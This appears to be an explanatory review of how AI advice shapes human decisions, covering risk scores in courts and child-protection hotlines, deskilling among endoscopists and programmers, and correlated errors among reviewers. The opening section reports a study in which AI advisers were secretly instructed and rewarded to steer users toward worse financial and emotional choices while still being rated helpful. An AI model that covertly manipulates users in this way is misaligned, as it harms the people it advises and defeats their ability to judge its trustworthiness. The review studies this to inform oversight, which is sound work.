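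One adviser was neutral. A second secretly aimed to steer users toward one of the worse options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the user ended up preferring that option, 50 for another worse option and none for the best. A third had the same aim and was also given established influence tactics. The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

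Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial decisions | Called helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

A helpfulness rating is therefore very weak evidence of whose interests an adviser serves. In a hypothetical pool of advisers, half are neutral and half have a hidden aim but use no special tactics. If a user calls one helpful after a financial decision, the chance that it has a hidden aim falls only from 50% to 47%. After an emotional decision, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%. A complaint about a financial adviser, however, would raise the chance to 84%.

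The influence tactics lowered the ratings but didn't reliably increase the effect on people's preferences. Participants may have been better at noticing pushy behaviour than at noticing where the conversation was leading. Some did say, unprompted, that the adviser might have ulterior motives.

The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. The advisers also had participants' personality profiles, which many real advisers wouldn't have. In a commentary, Bihorac asks what a hospital learns when its doctors report that they are satisfied with an AI system, and these results suggest it learns mostly that they like using it.

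### When the advice is gone

If people don't notice that advice has influenced them, they may have no reason to correct for it later. In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Volunteers classified tissue images for an invented disease, some with recommendations from an AI that made systematic errors on one kind of image. Those with the AI made the same errors, and continued to make them without it. None of the volunteers had experience with the disease to check the recommendations against, so a practising pathologist would probably be harder to mislead, although a trainee might not be.

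Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that biases can also pass from people to an AI and back. In one of their experiments, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and had a slight tendency to answer "sad". An AI trained on their answers had a stronger tendency to do so. New participants who interacted with this AI became more biased in their own judgments, and often didn't realise how much it had influenced them. Interacting with other people didn't have the same effect.

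An AI can exaggerate a bias without any fault in its training. Suppose people call an ambiguous set of faces sad 53% of the time. A program that always gives the most likely answer will call every such set sad. Anyone who learns from the program then sees far more consistent examples than the original group provided.

When an AI's biases carry over into a person's unaided judgments, its influence becomes harder to measure. Many experiments treat the answer a person gives before seeing advice as her independent judgment. But if she has used the system for a year, that answer may already contain its biases. Researchers would then mistake her agreement with the AI for independent agreement and underestimate the AI's influence.

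### What a disclosure or an interview can establish

Organisations often ask people to disclose whether they used AI. All 50 analysts in the Anthropic trial could truthfully have said yes, but that answer wouldn't have distinguished someone who adopted every one of the agent's preferences from someone who adopted half. Turner argues that asking people how much they relied on AI also gives an incomplete picture of its influence, and the estate agents' denials suggest that this would be true even of people with no reason to conceal it.

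An interview can reveal more, but mainly about what a person understands. Ma and colleagues asked their participants what their model predicted and from what information. Novices earned only 22% of the available marks and experts 51%, so the questions exposed gaps that weren't visible in a complete-looking notebook. Similar questions wouldn't have exposed the agent's influence on the analysts in the Anthropic trial, who could often give good reasons for their choices, because a person can fully understand an argument that she would never have thought of and would have rejected if she had heard the other side first.

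KIberblick reports that the researchers' conclusion challenges organisations' practice of treating a signature on a recommendation as proof of independent judgment. Better evidence has to come from the time of the decision. A dated note of the analyst's view before she consulted the agent would show whether she changed her mind, and a record of the conversation would show who raised each option first. Neither record would show whether she was right to change her mind.

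## What happened when courts and child-protection agencies adopted risk scores?

Professionals who work with risk scores often decide against them. A judge in Wisconsin departed from a pretrial tool's recommendation in about a quarter of cases, and hotline staff in Pennsylvania declined to investigate a third of the families their system flagged as most at risk. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers, by contrast, adopted 80% of the wrong answers they saw. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers planted the wrong answers in the puzzles, while nobody knows how many of the pretrial tool's recommendations were wrong. Scores have mostly not improved decisions in courts, but two randomised trials in child protection found that children did better when staff could see a score.

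### What a pretrial score contains

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides the terms on which the defendant can go free until trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-known tools for advising on this decision. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, and doesn't use race or gender.

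Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, and to have been rounded to make scoring easier. Another formula combines the scores with local policy, such as how much risk a county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The recommendation is therefore part prediction and part policy choice, and a judge may reject it because she disagrees with either part.

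Pretrial risk tools predict only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A judge who gives the score little weight may do so because it is weak evidence.

### The judge, the tool, and both together

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. It covered 1,891 first-arrest cases, and chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA in each one. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without depositing money. (Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, since some defendants pay it.) The published counts give these rates of cash bail:

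| The PSA recommended | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the PSA moved the judge's decisions towards whatever it recommended, but the changes nearly offset each other, so the overall rate barely changed. The judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without seeing it, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time, but the published counts give that figure for cases decided without it. Seeing the PSA reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points from 30.1%, an acceptance rate of about a fifth.

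It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because the records show when a defendant released on a signature bond misses court or commits a crime, but not when a judge required cash bail unnecessarily.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Apart from chance differences, the cases with and without the PSA contain the same share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 75 in 100. If the judge grants signature bonds to 60 of them without the PSA and 62 with it, unnecessary cash bail must have fallen from 15 to 13. The researchers don't need to know the 75, because the difference is 2 whatever the total. In general,

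$$U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}} = G_{\text{without}} - G_{\text{with}}$$

where *U* is the share of all cases with unnecessary cash bail and *G* is the share in which a defendant gets a signature bond and behaves well. Researchers can observe *G* directly.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to either type of mistake or to the total. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for men, women, white and non-white defendants.

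The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. Where it recommended cash and the judge granted a signature bond, they could see how the defendant behaved. They could not see how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond when the PSA recommended one but the judge demanded cash, which happened in about 9% of the cases decided without the PSA. For these cases, they calculated results under the best and worst assumptions about that behavior.

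For violent crime, the PSA alone made more mistakes than the judge, even under the assumptions most favourable to it. Its recommendations would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, and would have led to more unnecessary cash bail for all three outcomes. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

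These comparisons depend on how bad each mistake is. Only about 5% of defendants went on to commit a new violent crime, so a judge who never demanded cash would probably have made fewer mistakes by this count than the real judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied the weight given to each kind of mistake. For violent crime, the judge did better than the PSA if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. If the crime is more than about three times as bad, these data don't show which did better. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The data didn't favour the PSA under any weighting the researchers tried.

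The analysis used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and a better tool might have performed better on its own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges in that study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk, so their decisions had room to improve. But the study didn't test what judges would do if they saw the model's predictions.

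### What judges did with their discretion

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

In a later study of Kentucky, Alex Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. She used a natural experiment in which some cases came with a recommendation of lenient bail and others didn't. In borderline cases, the recommendation made lenient decisions considerably more common. Albright suggests that it protected judges' reputations if a released defendant committed a crime. Damage to reputation is the kind of personal consequence that McLaughlin and Spiess included in their model. If Albright is right, a court could change its judges'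 decisions by adding or removing a recommendation, without telling them anything new about the defendant.

Virginia instead used a risk score to find people convicted of less serious felonies who could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were lenient to young people despite their high risk. This leniency was a mistake only if the judges aimed solely to prevent crime. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable.

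Other overrides are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. Discretion allowed judges to consider culpability, but it may also have allowed racial bias to affect their sentences.

In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested the quality of overrides more directly, using data on 62 bail judges who received cases at random. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people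 with an out-of-state address, which predicted misconduct poorly.

This makes an override rate very hard to interpret. Judges who override 30% of recommendations could be correcting the tool's mistakes or adding their own. All these judges had information the algorithm lacked, but it didn't help most of them, because they also had to know which parts of it mattered.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. The first conclusion seems right for the tools researchers have studied, but the second goes somewhat too far, at least for the Wisconsin trial. Seeing the PSA changed some of the judge's decisions without making them more accurate on average, so new mistakes must have offset any corrections.

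### A fault in Allegheny County's tool

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a child-protection hotline, staff decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline staff a tool that uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the system labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

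De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions before and after the agency adopted the tool. Staff investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the agency had a limited number of investigators. But their choice of families changed, and the share they investigated among reports that should have had the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

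The county later discovered that some of its database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because among the families investigated in this range, staff opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others.

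The finding shows that staff didn't follow the scores blindly, but it doesn't show that they noticed the errors. They could read the original records and hear the caller's allegation, so a worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated more often.

False alarms are a better test of deference, because following them creates work and can distress a family. Staff investigated 57% of the families that the system wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all families with the label. They were more sceptical of the wrong labels but still acted on most of them. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, so 57% isn't an error rate. When a score was too high but below the top range, staff showed little sign of correcting it. Perhaps they worried more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary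 visit.

Overrides also changed who faced investigation. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that relying on the Allegheny tool alone would have led to Black children being investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, an *Extended Analysis* (2022) found that the main results held. Whether the smaller gap was fairer depends on how much danger the children were in. But one worker's explanation, reported in a GroupLens post with the same title as the original paper (2022), suggests that staff had a reason for departing from the score. The worker considered somebody's imprisonment a decade earlier irrelevant to a family's current situation.

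### A trial with children's health as the outcome

Comparing workers' decisions with a risk score can't show whether children were safer. To find out, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills linked a randomised trial in Colorado to hospital records. Their paper, *Better Together*, has the same title as the study of AI job interviews described earlier. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and for a random half of households they could see a score from 1 to 20. Teams recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of those cases. About 170 workers took part, whereas the Wisconsin trial, Grimon and Mills note, evaluated only one judge.

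Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six hospital measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the index. None of the six changes was significant at the usual 5% level, though all were in the right direction. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. This result was much clearer statistically, but the researchers hadn't planned to test it.

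The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than their counterparts in the control group, and investigators found injuries more often on the children they visited. The teams didn't follow the score in any obvious way. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it.

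The score may have helped by changing what the teams discussed. When it was available, their notes mentioned siblings and custody about 4 percentage points more often and contained more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". The score summarised a family's history, which may have given workers more time to consider what had changed. Grimon and Mills can't tell whether the score itself mattered or whether any prompt to think about that history would have worked.

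If this explanation is correct, the score improved the teams' judgment without replacing it, which is close to what Engelbart had in mind. An audit of overrides would have missed this improvement. A manager who checked whether the teams investigated more high-scoring families would have found no change and might have concluded that they were ignoring the tool.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had relied on the score alone and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favour, that a child whom staff had investigated would have done just as well without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, staff with the score did better than this best case for the score alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that staff with the score do better than staff alone is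 therefore stronger than the evidence that they do better than the score alone. Relying on the score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

### Why these professionals deferred less

Judges and child-protection workers usually have information that the tool doesn't use. The Colorado model didn't use the current allegation, so a child with no record could get a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI were given the same image or puzzle.

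These professionals also have goals that a risk score doesn't measure. A high score means that a child is likely to end up in foster care, but it doesn't show whether another investigation would help. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. State law prevented teams from investigating a report that didn't allege abuse or neglect, however high the score. Similarly, a judge who sentences a 19-year-old leniently may believe the score's prediction but not consider it a reason for prison.

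In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed hotline staff and found that both reasons influenced how far they relied on the tool, as did their beliefs about its limits and pressure from the organisation. Discretion therefore depends partly on how managers respond to overrides. The Colorado teams faced no penalty for ignoring the score, while Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels and still rejected a third of them. The formal right to override isn't enough by itself, since staff in some other systems have it but hardly ever use it.

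Previous training may have helped as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's staff had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and that newer workers might not catch the same errors. If so, studies done soon after a tool is introduced will underestimate how much people eventually defer to it.

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the scores less over time, whereas the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study rejected fewer of the AI's flags as they gained experience. One possible reason is that radiologists get more feedback. A radiologist can look at a flagged clot again and often see that the software was right. A judge who follows a score rarely learns whether her own choice would have turned out worse, so nothing encourages her to change an old habit. No study here tests this explanation, and the difference could also come from the accuracy of the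 tools or from workload.

### What a small average can hide

In the Wisconsin trial, the overall rate of cash bail barely changed, although defendants whom the PSA recommended for cash bail became about 8 percentage points more likely to get it. An average effect can also be small because advice has a large effect on some cases and none on the rest. In about half of the Colorado reports, the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. The score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations for children in these reports and had no effect on the other children, so the average reduction was 0.05. For the 16% of children with a recent hospital visit of a kind associated with maltreatment, the reduction was about 0.3 standard deviations.

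The largest differences may be in a few cases that hardly affect the average. Among children who had the highest possible score but whom the Colorado teams didn't investigate, those in the control group later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 when teams could see the score. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but a wrong decision can be most serious for these children.

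A randomised trial in Northampton County also found effects concentrated in one group, the children at highest predicted risk. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 children whose cases went to supervisors with or without a risk score. With the score, the highest-risk children received more services and went into foster care more often. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted more often on high scores. The two trials measured different decisions, so neither is a safe basis for predicting how staff elsewhere will use a score.

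Averages can also hide differences between the people who use a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's earlier paper on Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after courts adopted risk assessment. The gap grew because judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often.

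Differences between counties can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. For example, suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants in each of two counties. In one, 80 are white and 20 are Black, and the judge follows 80% of the recommendations. In the other, 20 are white and 80 are Black, and the judge follows 40%.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
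|---|---|---|
| Whiter county | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Other county | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Both counties | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

If both judges had released 40% of defendants before the tool was introduced, the overall release rate would have risen to 60%. White defendants would have received most of the benefit, and neither judge's records would show any difference between the groups.

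## Do people lose the skill to judge without the AI?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County learned to screen calls before they had a risk score, which may be why they caught some of its errors. People who start the job after a system arrives don't have that experience. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and the routine work gave them that practice. Failures also tend to be hard cases, so whoever steps in may need more skill than someone who does the job by hand every day.

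Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her time still had skills they had learned before automation, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have them.

Her argument applies to decision-support AI, but errors there are harder to notice. A failing industrial plant often sets off an alarm, while a wrong risk score looks just like a right one. People need their own skill to notice when the system is wrong, as well as to work when it is switched off.

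### Losing, never learning and no longer using

*Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, an article by the education company OnlineMedEd based on a 2025 framework from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes deskilling, in which a doctor's existing skill erodes, from never-skilling, in which the doctor never develops it. Mis-skilling means adopting the AI's errors as one's own reasoning, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did. A milder possibility is that people still have the skill but have stopped using it.

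The clearest example of people losing a skill involves automation without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A doctor may do worse without the AI for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. If she has stopped searching carefully, she should improve as soon as she has a reason to concentrate. If she has lost the skill, she needs practice, and if she never had it, she needs teaching. A fall in her unaided results doesn't show which of these is true.

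Some of the evidence that researchers cite for deskilling comes from people working with AI, not on their own. For example, a review by Heudel, summarised in the online bibliography Human-AI Coevolution, includes a finding that radiologists raised more false alarms after wrong AI prompts, a mistake that people whose skills are intact can also make.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known study of deskilling in medicine is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction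 and three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

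However, the study was not randomised, and the software was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and more than a third of all patients had no recorded reason for referral. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on inspection time.

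The procedures done with AI in the later period add to the doubt. The detection rate in those was 25.3%, which is also lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so if the doctors had merely become worse without it, one would expect the AI to make up the loss. A lower rate on both kinds of day fits a change in patients or workload at least as well as a change in skill. (After adjustment, the difference between the AI-assisted procedures and the earlier ones could be due to chance.)

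The fall was also very uneven. The rates for each centre, some of them calculated here from the published counts, are:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, in procedures without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three anyway. The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a decrease that could be due to chance.

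If the effect is real, the doctors probably didn't forget how to judge without the AI, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suggest that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI, which would mean they had stopped using the skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall.

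van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among those who responded in letters to the journal. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez likewise grades the finding as a "signal". That seems about right.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested how well endoscopists performed after they stopped using AI. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

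| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists includes a fall to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI hadn't improved their results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

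The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret because beginners ought to improve. By the last phase they had been in the study for nearly two years on average, yet their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. This comparison adjusts for differences between the endoscopists but not between their patients. The beginners may have already reached a plateau, as another study found trainees did after about 300 colonoscopies, or the AI may have slowed their learning. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group of beginners who never used AI. The data are also limited, since three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

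Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely. That would make sense if they had stopped searching carefully and then started again. So far, though, this is only a possible explanation, and the two studies may not conflict.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 endoscopists over three years. In procedures without AI, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others didn't change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the study covered one centre and that the software's developers were among the researchers. It also contrasts the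 Japanese results with a decline among doctors in Poland, whom it incorrectly describes as "less experienced"; all of them were highly experienced.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without the AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Patients with more serious disease may also have ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the researchers' efforts to match the groups. In that case, the detection rates without AI would be a poor measure of skill, and the study would be less reassuring than it looks.

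### What programmers didn't learn

There is much better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All were new to Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They were told to finish two tasks as fast as they could, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

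In Anthropic's study, the group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. Using AI didn't make participants significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to supervise an AI that writes code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI into six groups by how they used it. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three groups that left most of the thinking to the AI, and from 65% to 86% in the three that asked for explanations or worked to understand the code. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

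*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other trials that randomised the kind of help. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on the practice problems and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

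AI can also train people directly. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a very large effect. Unlike decision-support AI, which usually offers an answer for the person to review, this AI gave feedback on the person's own attempt.

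Trainees who judge cases with AI probably learn less too, as the programmers did, but the size of the effect may differ. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. A trainee radiologist learns in a similar way when a supervisor corrects her reading, and if she sees the AI's marks from the start, she may never form a reading of her own to be corrected. A bail judge gets so little feedback, even without a risk score, that using one reduces her learning less. The programming study also lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, while expertise in judging cases takes years to build.

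### When a skill can safely lapse

People have let many skills go without much harm. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilot, and argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this shift safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

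The first condition depends partly on how often the AI is missing. Suppose the Polish decline is real, and that the same doctors find 8.1 points more with AI than without it, as in the randomised trials. If *s* is the share of procedures done with AI, the overall detection rate changes by

$$8.1s - 6.0$$

percentage points compared with before the AI arrived. A clinic that uses AI for every patient gains 2.1 points, while one that uses it for half of them loses about 2. The break-even share is 74%. On these assumptions, a clinic that worries about deskilling could reasonably respond by using the AI more.

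That response works only if the AI's errors don't matter much or somebody can catch them. Calculators almost never make mistakes, and a shopper who can't do long division can still see that three coffees shouldn't cost £90. She checks the result with a simpler skill than the one she gave up. Similarly, a driver who can't read a map can still see that the road ahead is flooded.

The argument fails when checking the AI requires the skill that the AI has replaced. Polyp detection is a partial example. An endoscopist who judges every box the software draws keeps practising how to recognise a polyp, so she can probably still reject false alarms. But to find a polyp the software has missed, she has to search the bowel herself, which she has stopped practising. Laboratory tests can confirm only what she removes, so a missed growth may not come to light until years later, as a cancer.

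A single job can involve both skills that AI may make less important and skills people need to judge its work. In programming, Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI improves, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They tested reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, because a person needs these skills to tell whether the AI's code is right.

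### A trial that could settle it

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off. They define a "drift rate" as the change in unaided performance, *Q*, divided by the time between tests:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{Q(t_2) - Q(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

They treat negative drift as a sign of deskilling and zero or positive drift as a sign that skill is preserved. This would miss a trainee who learns more slowly because of AI. If she improves by 2 points a year with AI but would have improved by 6 without it, her drift is positive even though AI has cost her 4 points a year. Detecting this loss requires comparing the drift of people with AI to that of similar people without it.

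A good trial would randomise doctors, or whole departments, to work with or without AI for several years, and would analyse trainees and experienced staff separately. Most trials of these systems randomise patients instead, which exposes every doctor to the AI. Everyone would take the same unaided tests beforehand and every six months or so, using past cases with known answers. The tests should include cases that the AI gets wrong, to show whether people can still check it.

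Researchers could separate lost skill from unused skill by comparing these tests with unaided performance in ordinary work. Doctors who do well when they know they're being tested but badly on a normal day without AI still have the skill. To see whether any loss reverses, researchers could take the AI away from half of its users near the end of the study and test them for some months afterwards. Fan also recommends varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback, which would show whether the type of help matters for trainees.

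Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Polish study. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 procedures per group if every procedure is independent. But results from the same doctor resemble each other, so the trial would probably need dozens of doctors in each group. Doctors willing to work without AI may also become harder to find. ThePrint reports that the share of doctors who use AI daily rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

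## What happens when many decision-makers receive the same advice?

If a doctor has lost the skill to catch an AI's errors, a colleague who checks her work may still catch them. Hospitals use second readers for this reason, and courts use appeals and panels of judges. These checks work only if people make different mistakes, and people who have all seen the same advice are more likely to make the same ones.

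### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same cancer 1% of the time. More generally, if each misses a share *q* and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

$$q^2 + \rho q(1 - q)$$

If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same cancer in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases. Each would then catch only 45% of the cancers the other missed, instead of the 90% expected if their errors were independent, although neither has become less accurate.

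Panels that average their estimates have the same problem. If the errors of *n* judges each have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2[1 + (n - 1)\rho]}{n}$$

Averaging the estimates of ten independent judges would cut the variance to a tenth of a single judge's. If the judges' estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten cuts it only to 55%, about the same as 1.8 independent judges would. Adding more judges barely helps, because even an unlimited number would equal only 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation, or two in this case.

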